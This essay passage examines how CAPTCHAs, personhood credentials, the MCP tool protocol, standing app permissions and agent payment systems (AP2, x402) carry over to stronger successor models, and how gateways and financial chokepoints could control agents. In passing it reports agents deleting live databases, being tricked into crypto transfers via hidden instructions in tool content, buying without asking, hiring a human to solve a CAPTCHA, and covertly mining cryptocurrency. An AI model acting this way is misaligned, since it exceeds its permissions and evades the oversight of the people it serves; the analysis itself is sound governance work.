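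This gap may not last much longer than the previous one. When Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on their own puzzles, its score rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly higher than the score of Kimi K3, a far larger model.

Even the current gap offers little protection against a profitable scheme. In the example above, an attempt by the better agent was worth 50 cents. If the scammer also had to pass one of the new puzzles each time, an attempt would still be worth 37 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 16 cents with Kimi K3, both more than the 10-cent cost. This calculation assumes that failing a puzzle has no further consequences, such as a block on the scammer's connection.

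Criminals didn't need AI to get past CAPTCHAs. Adler and colleagues note that bots can send the puzzles to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent. Even if each attempt costs a full cent, a scheme that earns $50 per success loses money only if it succeeds less than once in 5,000 tries. CAPTCHAs still discourage casual automation, but a stronger agent would gain little from inheriting infrastructure that let it skip them.

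### Who bears the cost

In *Beyond the Sum*, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) accept that websites once needed CAPTCHAs and similar measures to keep out malicious programs, but argue that these now block legitimate agents. They want services to publish descriptions that agents can read, and to let agents open accounts without a person's help. Both work at Fewsats, a payments startup that would benefit from such changes, though this doesn't make their complaint wrong.

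*AgentBay* (2025), which describes a system that lets a person take over from an agent, reports that agents failed to get past CAPTCHAs 36% of the time and always needed a person to enter passwords. With human help, the success rate rose above 95%, and each intervention took 15 to 30 seconds on average.

CAPTCHAs also burden people. If a million visitors each spent 33 seconds on one of the spatial puzzles and failed as often as the researchers who tested the puzzles, they would spend about 9,200 hours in total, and 59,000 would fail. The burden is heaviest for some disabled people. A blind visitor can't solve a puzzle made of pictures, and someone with a tremor may be unable to drag an object precisely. Websites that respond to better AI with harder visual puzzles will exclude more disabled visitors.

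Honest users may also be the most likely to give up when a CAPTCHA or manual checkout stops their agent. Chan and colleagues make this point about other barriers, such as agents' unreliability and the lack of ways to correct mistakes, which can hold back beneficial uses of agents but matter much less to a determined criminal.

The objection is strong for CAPTCHAs, which take up honest visitors' time and cost a scammer less than a cent each. It is weaker for obstacles that need a person's attention. If each attempt requires half a minute of a person's help, someone buying a single train ticket is barely inconvenienced, but a scammer making 100,000 attempts would need more than 800 hours of help.

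Some of the proposed remedies would help scammers too. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino expect companies to create and delete agents thousands of times per second, and suggest letting agents generate their own identities at that speed. If a website bans one of these agents, its owner can soon send another under a new identity. As a partial answer, the two authors propose that an agent could carry cryptographic proof that a trusted party created it, but this protection depends on how hard it is to become a trusted party.

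### Proving that someone is a person

Adler and colleagues propose making that step depend on a digital credential that AI can't fake. This personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which person. The scheme assumes that AI systems can't pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

A person first enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that the person exists and has not already received a credential from it. This check has to involve something offline, such as appearing in person or showing a physical document. When a website later requires proof of personhood, the holder's device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the visitor holds a valid credential and, if the visitor agrees, that nobody has used it on that website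 before.

The scheme depends on two rules. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at every website, so websites and issuers can't link the person's activity even if they share records. Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers. People could then choose between issuers and hold a few credentials each, but not enough to run large numbers of fake accounts.

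A scammer can easily replace a banned fake account that costs eight cents. But if a website allows only one account per credential, a banned user needs another real person's credential to return, however capable the user's agent is.

A person who holds a credential might be willing to lend it. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for bots. They recommend limiting how many accounts a credential can open and checking regularly that the original holder still has it. With a limit of one account per website, lenders would give up their own access to the site, which should raise the price they charge.

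The scheme also has drawbacks for privacy and access. Issuers need to keep some information about who has enrolled. A dishonest website could ask for a photo of a passport on the pretext of renewing a credential, and ordinary browser tracking would continue. People who fear that someone could trace their words to them may speak less freely even if the cryptography works.

A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. About 850 million people have no official identification, so a system based on government documents would initially exclude many of them. Adler and colleagues think the alternative could be worse, because websites overwhelmed by AI might demand full legal identification instead.

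The design is still developing. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) aims to give it a rigorous mathematical basis and to let people prove other facts about themselves, such as their age. This would be useful, but it would give websites more reasons to ask for personal information.

The best-known attempt to put the idea into practice is World, a company associated with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which verifies people by scanning their irises. Proof of Talk, a conference blog, reports that World claimed nearly 18 million verified people in April 2026, an unaudited figure, and that privacy regulators in several countries have acted against the company. At a discussion of World's system covered by Biometric Update, one speaker warned of "latent surveillance", tracking capabilities that may be built into widely used login services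 and technical standards.

*Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) reports that World's AgentKit lets verified people delegate their proof of personhood to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues had suggested this use because it would let a website accept agents while limiting how many each person may run. But the proof shows only that a verified person delegated it to the agent. It doesn't identify that person, which would require identity binding, or show that anyone is watching what the agent buys. A shop that replaces its manual checkout with such a credential can still limit the number of agents per person, but it loses the customer's final review of the order.

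## Tool protocols and what a new model inherits

The publisher in the magazine example would probably offer its renewal tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google also support it. Several generations of models have used it since then, so its history is a partial test of premise 2, the claim that infrastructure built for one model works for any later one.

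Suppose ten agent products need to work with 1,000 services. Without a common protocol, developers have to write 10,000 connectors. With one, they add support for it once to each product and each service, or 1,010 times in total. An eleventh product then requires one more implementation instead of 1,000 more connectors. A new model inside an existing product needs no new connectors in either case, because the product already has them. MCP therefore saves the most work for companies launching new agent products.

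### How a tool call works

In MCP, the client is the part of the agent's harness that deals with outside tools, and the server is a small program that offers them. The magazine renewal would go as follows:

1. The client asks the publisher's server what tools it has. The server returns a list that gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it needs, here an account number and a choice of plan.
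2. The client puts this list into the model's prompt, together with the user's request.
3. The model writes a request that names the renewal tool and fills in the inputs. So far it has only produced text.
4. The client checks whether the user's settings allow the call, and asks the user if they don't. It then sends the request to the server with an access token, a string of characters which shows that the user has authorised the client.
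5. The server checks the token, renews the subscription and returns a receipt. The client adds the receipt to the prompt, and the model decides what to do next.

The publisher's server never deals with the model directly. If the developer switches the client to a new model, the same list appears in that model's first prompt, and the client sends requests with the same token. The publisher doesn't have to do anything and may not know that the model has changed.

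A better model can do more with the same tools. Suppose a task takes 20 calls and one wrong call ruins it. A model that gets each call right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of such tasks, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes about 82%. The improvement takes effect as soon as the developer switches models. A better model may also find uses the user never considered. Someone might connect a mailbox so an agent can summarise newsletters, but a more skilled model could use the same connection to find password-reset emails and get into other accounts.

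### Authorisation came later

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no standard way for a server to check who a client was acting for. The protocol's March 2025 change log lists a new authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard that apps use to request access to a user's Google Drive. By then, developers had published thousands of tools.

Under this framework, the client sends the user to the service's own login page, where the user signs in and sees what access the client requests. The service then issues a token with a limited scope, which might allow the client to read messages but not send them. The client attaches the token to each call, so the model needs no password.

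Later revisions fixed weaknesses in this arrangement, according to the Model Context Protocol's change logs. The June 2025 revision requires clients to specify which server a token is for, which stops a malicious server from obtaining a token meant for another service. The November 2025 revision lets clients start with narrow access and request more when a task calls for it.

The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (Jaiswal, 2026), calls it the biggest update since the protocol's launch. According to Model Context Protocol's 2026 change log, the new version removes the opening handshake and the sessions that linked one request to the next. Each request now carries the technical details the server needs, and clients should identify themselves in each one. But the client is a program such as ChatGPT, which can keep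 the same name when the model inside it changes. The new version also strengthens authorisation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

An OAuth permission is tied to a user, a client and a scope, so changing the model doesn't affect it. A protocol change may be more disruptive, because if nobody updates an old server, new clients may eventually be unable to use it, however good their models are.

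### What 177,436 tools can do

Many developers post their MCP servers online, which makes it possible to study what agents could do with them. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates, entries that no user had starred, and entries without clearly defined tools, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove anything that wasn't a real server. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

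The same model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. As a check, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time. The model also classified the tools by the kind of work they were for, which was harder. People agreed with it 78% of the time but often disagreed with one another.

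Stein estimated use by counting monthly downloads from two large software registries, which had figures for about a fifth of the servers. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% overall in 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, accounted for much of this growth.

Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, while business and finance accounted for 18% of the tools and 5% of downloads. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. In medicine, for example, tools can process images but not authorise prescriptions. Finance, however, has unusually many tools for high-stakes work, including a growing number that can make payments.

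Downloads are a rough guide to use, partly because Stein counts each one as a use of every tool on the server. Each download of a popular browser server with 20 tools for clicking and typing would count as 20 uses of action tools, even if the agent only read a page.

The download figures also leave out the ready-made connectors in consumer chatbots and many servers that companies host themselves. They are good evidence that programmers now install more tools for taking action, but much weaker evidence of what consumer agents do. Stein compared them with Smithery's usage counts, in which software and IT tools made up 80% of use, so the download figures probably lean somewhat towards programmers.

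The number of public tools grew about 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, and AI systems helped build many of them. The share of new servers built with AI assistance rose from 6% to 62% by the end of that period. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if it had a single sign of it, such as a settings file for a coding assistant, so the figure doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote. Stein may also have missed AI assistance that left no sign.

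### Dots and standing permissions

Most people who use agents will never install an MCP server, but will press a button to connect an account. Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own computer and works across the apps its user has connected, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user lets them use.

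According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the user must disconnect an app or an administrator must disable it to remove its access. The connection is a standing permission, which someone grants once and which remains valid when the model behind the agent changes. An agent can also use some connections when the user isn't there. For example, a new Gmail message can automatically start a task in ChatGPT.

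OpenAI separates access to an account from approval of particular actions. *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking before every use to allowing all supported actions without prompts. OpenAI labels the last option as elevated risk and offers it only for some apps. A user who switches back to "Always ask" will see more prompts, but the app stays connected. For Dots, users can write rules about what the agent may do alone, and OpenAI runs a separate check before the agent acts.

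Some actions need approval every time. If a user connects a brokerage account, each trade requires its own confirmation, and OpenAI states that a saved permission "is not standing permission to trade". Companies can therefore choose to limit standing permissions to actions that are easy to reverse.

The models behind Dots changed within weeks of the product's launch in September 2026. On 3 November, *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reported that Dots would choose automatically among several models, including GPT-6 Astra and the new GPT-6.1 Terra, and could use more than one for a single job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that the new model scored 15 percentage points higher than the previous Terra on a test of professional computer tasks, at about a third of the cost.

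Terra only matched GPT-6 Astra on that test, so adding it probably made Dots cheaper rather than much more capable. Lower cost also matters, because it lets more people use agents with standing permissions. According to Forlini, OpenAI had offered Dots only to subscribers paying $100 a month or more until December, when it opened them to those paying $20 and credited more efficient models for the change.

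OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rates Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Much can therefore depend on what it has access to. A connected code repository could be much more useful for a cyberattack than a connected calendar.

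### Notice and consent when the model changes

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists several changes that can lead to a new review. They concern what an app can access or do, not which model uses it.

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| An app needs wider access to an account | The user or an administrator may have to authorise it again |
| A developer adds new actions to an app | Administrators can decide in advance whether new actions start switched on or off |
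| A new model arrives in ChatGPT's Work and Codex | OpenAI announces it in release notes, and Enterprise members need permission to use it |
| A new model arrives behind Dots | OpenAI announces it publicly, and Dots select it automatically |

Businesses have the most control. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* say that members could use Terra in Work and Codex only if they had permission for both the model and the product, and that administrators could review this access. That comes close to fresh consent, although an administrator gives it on behalf of everyone else. Dots are switched on by default for Enterprise customers, as OpenAI announced in December, whereas new apps generally start switched off.

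Individual subscribers get public notice, which they may not read. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* told them to choose Terra from a list but also warned that it might replace another model in some default settings, so someone who had kept the default could get a different model without choosing it. OpenAI's help pages on connected apps don't describe any step where users must reapprove their connections when the model changes.

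There are good reasons not to ask users for permission every time the model changes. An agent that switches between models during a single task could prompt users so often that they would soon approve requests without reading them. A new model may also be safer than the old one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published about a week before the report that Dots would use Terra, includes sections on malicious instructions hidden in content and on whether Terra respects automatic review. The developer therefore tests a new model before it inherits users' connections, even if the users have no say.

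These reasons are weaker when the new model is much more capable, because the user agreed to the connection with a less capable agent in mind. Some proposals would tie each approval to a model version. Requiring new consent only when a model crosses a threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating, would bother users less. OpenAI could probably enforce such a rule, since the apps available in ChatGPT already depend partly on the model.

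### Stronger models and the harm that followed

When MCP appeared, Anthropic's best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same protocol now serves models as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and developers didn't have to rebuild their tools for each generation in between. Premise 2 holds well for the tools themselves. It also holds for most personal connections to ChatGPT, but less fully for businesses that control access to each model. Other AI companies may handle consent differently.

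The harm so far is harder to connect to MCP. Stein cites agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and criminals who tricked agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Stein doesn't trace these incidents to MCP in particular, and a company could use a short script to give an agent the same database access.

MCP creates some risks of its own. Tool descriptions and results go into the model's prompt, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them. A shared format also makes it easy to install a stranger's server. OpenAI does not verify custom apps. Its *App Security Whitepaper* advises administrators to watch for hidden instructions when they test custom MCP tools. Only owners and administrators can add such tools to a business account, and each user must then link an account before using them.

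Attacks that used AI rose sharply in autumn 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in such attacks since September.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers combined automated hacking frameworks, originally designed for testing defences, with cheap open models or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network.

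The NCSC found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that the agents used familiar hacking tools. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, and standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw.

The NCSC attributed the change to cheap models and widely available frameworks, not to consumers' connected accounts or a common tool protocol. Some frameworks may use MCP internally, but a skilled attacker could connect the same hacking tools without it. Agents also did much of the work in an earlier espionage campaign. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* recounts Anthropic's finding that a group called GTG-1002 used agents to map targets, exploit flaws and analyse the intelligence gathered.

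The autumn attacks look like a small infrastructure overhang of another kind. Developers built frameworks to help defenders, and attackers could run those frameworks with any cheap model that was good enough. The published accounts don't separate the effect of better models from that of better frameworks, so we can't tell how large this overhang was.

Standing permissions could make such attacks worse. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The NCSC warns that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. An access token for a connected app is such a key, so each connection a user forgets gives attackers another token to steal.

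Two years of mostly limited harm are also weak evidence about the strongest models, which have only just arrived. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC called this a significant step up in capability. The record therefore supports premise 2 much more clearly than it shows how much harm a highly capable successor could do with the same connections.

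### A single place to log and filter

A common protocol also helps people supervise agents. A company can send all its agents' MCP traffic through a gateway, a program that records requests and blocks forbidden ones. mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains that every request sent over the web must now include a header giving the request type and, for a tool call, the tool's name, so a gateway can allow a search and block a deletion without reading the rest of the message. Standard tracking labels also let the company follow one task across several servers.

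Such rules carry over to new models as easily as the tools do. A gateway that blocks deletions for today's agent will also block them for its successor, unless the successor finds another route. In connected apps, an administrator can similarly switch off particular actions for everyone, and some business customers can review logs of how their staff use apps.

Regulators can also learn from the protocol. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with the Bank of England on using Stein's method to watch for new financial tools. An unofficial tool for moving money may appear in a public directory well before large companies add the same function to their products, giving authorities some warning.

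This oversight works best for narrow tools. When a gateway receives a request to transfer cryptocurrency, the stakes are roughly clear from the request, but a request to click a button in a browser could close an advert or empty an account. General-purpose tools made up half of all downloads in February 2026. MCP also lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but a dishonest developer can mislabel it.

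Agents with a suitable key can also bypass the protocol and call a service's API directly. A company can reduce this problem by giving the keys to the gateway instead of the agent, so that the agent can reach the service only through the gateway. Stein expects monitoring public tools to stop being useful if agents begin to build their own tools as they need them.

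## Agents that pay: card networks and cryptocurrency wallets

An agent with money can buy things its user never connected it to, such as computing power, data or a person's help, whereas connecting a mailbox gives it only a fixed set of new abilities. Denton recalls in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that in 2023 GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA.

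Companies have built two kinds of payment system for agents. Card networks have extended their existing systems, so a bank or payment company can still refuse a charge. Cryptocurrency companies use permissionless payment rails, such as public blockchains, which any person or program can use without an institution's approval.

### Signing a mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a common format for recording what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* notes that AP2 doesn't move money itself. A card network, a bank transfer or a stablecoin does that. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes two linked records: a checkout mandate for what the agent is buying, and a payment mandate for how it pays. The magazine renewal would go roughly as follows:

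1. The user signs the conditions, such as the publisher's name, an $80 limit and an expiry date.
2. The agent asks the publisher for a renewal. The publisher returns a signed order with a price of, say, $72.
3. The agent's software produces a checkout mandate for that order and a payment mandate for the $72.
4. The publisher checks the checkout mandate. The payment company checks the payment mandate, and the user's bank approves or declines the charge.
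5. The user gets a receipt. If there is a dispute later, both sides can use the mandates as evidence.

The shopping standard UCP uses AP2. Its *AP2 mandates* requires the checkout mandate to contain the publisher's signed order, so neither side can change the terms afterwards without invalidating a signature. Version 0.2 of AP2 added payments made when the user isn't present, according to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, a third-party site.

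Mastercard developed a similar scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google. The Universal Commerce Protocol blog's *Agent payments protocol* reports that both schemes now belong to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys. Visa's scheme relies on the agent card credentials that ChatGPT already uses.

Adoption has been uneven. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* reports that Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent. It also reports that OpenAI decided in March 2026 to close Instant Checkout, its earlier way of selling goods inside ChatGPT. Three months later, OpenAI and Visa announced their partnership.

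How well a mandate protects a user depends on its conditions. Denton describes an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking the journalist using it. A mandate with a $10 limit would have let the payment company decline the charge, but a mandate to "buy groceries for up to $100" would have allowed it.

A successor model inherits any unexpired mandate, along with its limits. These limits protect individuals better than they protect the financial system. If ten million people had each approved $80, a fault in the one model behind their agents could misdirect up to $800 million. The banks could stop further charges and reverse many completed ones, but they would have to handle millions of disputes at once.

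### Signing a transfer

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a reply that web servers have been able to send since the 1990s but almost never used. Payment is usually in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth a fixed amount, in this case one dollar. The company Circle issues USDC. Suppose an agent needs a share price that a data company sells for one cent:

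1. The agent's software requests the share price.
2. The company's server replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet, a program that holds the secret key to its funds, signs an authorisation to transfer one cent.
4. The software repeats its request and attaches the authorisation.
5. A facilitator, a service that relays x402 payments, checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The server then sends the share price.

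The agent needs no account with the data company, and nobody has to approve the purchase. This suits very small payments. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) points out that the fee for a card payment of a few cents can exceed the price of the service.

Human approval would also cost too much for very small payments. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* estimates that spending 5 to 15 seconds confirming a payment adds 3 to 10 cents to its cost, if the person's time is worth $25 an hour. That is acceptable for a magazine subscription but several times the price of a one-cent stock quote.

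x402 itself sets no spending limit and doesn't check that the seller delivered. Wallet providers can add limits. According to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026), developers who use Amazon's agent payment service can set a budget and an expiry time for each session, and the service checks each payment against the budget before signing it. Without such a check, whatever holds the key can spend the whole balance. A new model behind the same agent inherits all of it.

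| | Mandate and card | x402 and stablecoin |
|---|---|---|
| Who can identify the payer? | The bank knows the cardholder, and the credential can show that an agent made the purchase | Anyone can see the wallet's address, but usually only an exchange or wallet provider that has checked its customer can attach a name |
| Who can block the payment? | The merchant, the payment company, the card network or the bank | A wallet provider that enforces a budget, the facilitator, or the stablecoin's issuer |
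| Who can reverse it? | The merchant through a refund, or the bank through a dispute | In practice only the recipient, by sending the money back |

The two designs are beginning to merge. Grigera Naón reports that Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google are among the 40 founding members of the x402 Foundation, which launched in July 2026. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes a competing standard for payments between programs, which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo built with contributions from Visa. AP2 can also authorise stablecoin payments. A mandate attached to such a payment would prove that the user agreed to it, but wouldn't make it reversible.

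### How much agents spend through x402

The most widely quoted figures come from *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*, which the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis published on 14 October 2026, according to *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026). Chainalysis counted about 1,500 x402 payments up to the middle of 2025 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. By the third quarter of 2026, the total had passed 138 million. More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents.

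The total value is modest. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial technology site, reports more than 165 million x402 payments across all blockchains, worth over $50 million in total, or about 30 cents each on average.

Chainalysis chose x402 because its designers built it for commerce between agents, so the company's total includes payments from any program that uses x402. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis from the rival company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that an ordinary script or a scheduled job leaves the same record on the blockchain as an agent.

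Even x402 payments are hard to identify in blockchain data. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the request and the 402 reply never reach the blockchain, so a payment looks like any other authorised transfer of USDC. The data company Bitquery counted 18.3 million transfers of this kind in August 2026, worth $2.59 billion. Most of that money moved on the Arbitrum blockchain, and Bitquery notes that exchanges and services that move funds between blockchains make the same kind of transfer.

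*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the traffic was real trade. It counted only transfers relayed by known facilitators, and found 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. Chainalysis's total was already slightly higher three months earlier, so the two counts must use different rules.

Fast, regular, tiny payments usually suggest fake trading, but honest agents also pay this way. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's control. They traced who had funded each wallet and where the recipients sent the money, and used this to group wallets that appeared to belong together.

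| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to one linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the recipient has no known link to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. Inflating the count this way is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees. The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to only about $356,000. Other people made payments to get PING, a speculative token that buyers could create only by paying through x402. FintecDaily attributes much of x402's early growth to PING.

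Internal payments may still reflect real business. A company that holds wallets for its customers' agents could fund them all from one account, which would make them look like a linked group. Ling and colleagues put independent trade between $188,000, the amount that demonstrably reached an advertised service, and $20.3 million, the amount they couldn't show to be fictitious.

TRM found $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge tried to isolate the payments made by agents. Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Hodge also used two tests to identify agents among the payers. The looser test counted payers whose payments were small and varied. The stricter test also required months of activity, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments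 to more than one seller.

By these tests, agents accounted for 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining value, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. An agent that repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price would fail both tests, so the true figure could be higher.

Chainalysis also reports signs that x402 use is becoming routine. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and about 90% of active wallets received another deposit within 30 days. But an operator who used a script to fund and run hundreds of wallets would produce the same pattern. x402 can currently handle far more payments than agents are making.

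### Autonomy, anonymity and automaticity

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that this access creates kinds of harm that don't arise when agents use ordinary money. Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that can hold tokens and pay them out automatically. Usually nobody, including the author, can change a smart contract once it is published. In the paper's hypothetical example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it likes, and the agent publishes a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

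"Autonomy" here means how hard it is to stop such an agent or undo what it has done. No bank can freeze the scheme's account, and the contract could keep attracting victims after someone shut down the agent. The same would be true if a person had published the contract, but the police can arrest a person, who may then hand over the key or return the money. They can't pressure an agent in this way, although they can usually pressure whoever set it up.

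The difference is greatest for agents that run on decentralised networks of computers, which some companies already offer, because there may be no single operator to switch them off. Mistakes are also harder to undo. Attackers tricked AIxbt, an agent with its own wallet, into sending them about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. Criminals trick people in similar ways, so the risk depends on how often agents fall for it and how much money they hold.

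Marino and Juels use "anonymity" to mean that a blockchain address doesn't reveal its owner. This protects criminals as well as agents. Investigators often identify an address's owner when that person exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money, which most people eventually need for rent and food. An agent buying only data and computing power might never need to make that exchange.

Anonymity also prevents observers from telling whether an agent or a person is behind a harmful transaction, and so from measuring how much harm agents do. This problem is new, and the wide ranges reported by Ling and colleagues and by Hodge show how serious it is. But pseudonyms can give less protection than they seem to. The 112 busiest wallets made just over half of the x402 payments on Base, and when Ling and colleagues grouped wallets by operator, the three largest operators accounted for more than half.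 These operators may not have tried to hide, though, and a careful agent could use a mixer, a service that pools many people's funds to obscure where they came from.

"Automaticity" refers to smart contracts that pay accomplices without either side having to trust the other. For example, a contract could offer a reward for a stolen password and pay as soon as somebody supplied one that worked. Juels and other co-authors described such criminal contracts in 2016, well before today's agents, so this is the least new of the three. An agent might still gain more from them than a person would, because it has no reputation to offer a wary accomplice. The contract has to be able to verify that the accomplice did the job, which is much easier for a password than for a physical crime.

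Marino and Juels anticipate the objection that these are familiar blockchain harms with an AI system in place of a person. They reply that agents can act on a much larger scale, make more errors, and seek money as a means to other goals. These are good reasons to expect more harm, but mostly of familiar kinds. The exception is an agent that no person controls, because society usually deals with untraceable money by finding and punishing the people using it.

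Most of this infrastructure is older than the agents, which matters for the overhang argument. A successor would have found public blockchains, stablecoins and the software for using them anyway. Marino and Juels accept that an agent could write its own tools for using a blockchain. They also report that researchers at Alibaba found an agent mining cryptocurrency through covert network connections without being told to. A ready-made wallet would add little to what such an agent could do. x402 could add more by increasing the number of businesses that will sell to an unidentified program.

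### Finance as a point of control

Denton reaches a more hopeful conclusion in a September 2025 article. Governments can control the training of powerful AI partly through advanced chips, because chips are easy to detect and count, and the few companies that make them can refuse to sell. Denton argues that finance has similar properties and could be used to control AI after its release. Payments can be measured, and most of them pass through a few banks and card networks that can observe and block them.

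The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call such nodes chokepoints. Governments already use them to enforce sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules. Denton writes that these controls can be imperfect as long as they make unwanted activity difficult enough.

Denton proposes giving agents access to money in a form the authorities can take back, and relaxing the rules later if fears about agents prove exaggerated. People would keep their current financial freedom, while wallets controlled by agents would face extra rules. Denton lists five possible controls, which would work much better on cards than on a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the agent holds.

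| Denton's control | Cards | Cryptocurrency wallets held by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registration of agents' wallets | The card credential can already identify the agent | An unregistered wallet works just as well |
| Tighter management of APIs | Payment companies choose which programs may connect | Any program can submit a transfer to a public blockchain |
| Limits on purpose, number or value | The payment company can enforce them | The wallet's own software has to enforce them |
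| Flagging of unusual payments | The bank can compare a payment with the customer's history | Anyone can watch the payments, but not see who is making them |
| Powers to cut agents off in an emergency | A card network can suspend agents' credentials | A stablecoin issuer can freeze addresses it has identified |

Hodge's findings suggest that two of the controls would need redesigning for x402. Public registers of agents are voluntary, and most owners don't use them. Banks' monitoring systems look for large or unusually frequent payments. x402 payments are below almost every value limit but exceed almost every frequency limit, so these systems would miss many of them or raise far too many alarms.

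Denton also claims that an AI system without access to finance can't act on a meaningful scale. This is probably true of an agent that has to buy what it needs, but a hacking agent can use stolen cloud accounts instead. Financial controls would do little to stop attacks that reuse exposed credentials.

### Freezing a stablecoin

Denton accepts that agents could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, but argues that most useful economic activity, including hiring and procurement, still involves regulated finance, so an agent would eventually have to exchange its cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Denton adds that decentralised networks tend to develop central nodes, such as large exchanges and stablecoin issuers, which can become chokepoints.

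The second prediction describes x402 well. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value was in USDC, which Circle can freeze. On Base, one facilitator relayed about 64% of the payments. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026), an article on a pro-Bitcoin site, criticises x402 for depending on Circle's token and a blockchain that Coinbase controls. Although this dependence is a weakness for people who want money beyond the reach of institutions, it helps anyone who wants to be able to stop an agent.

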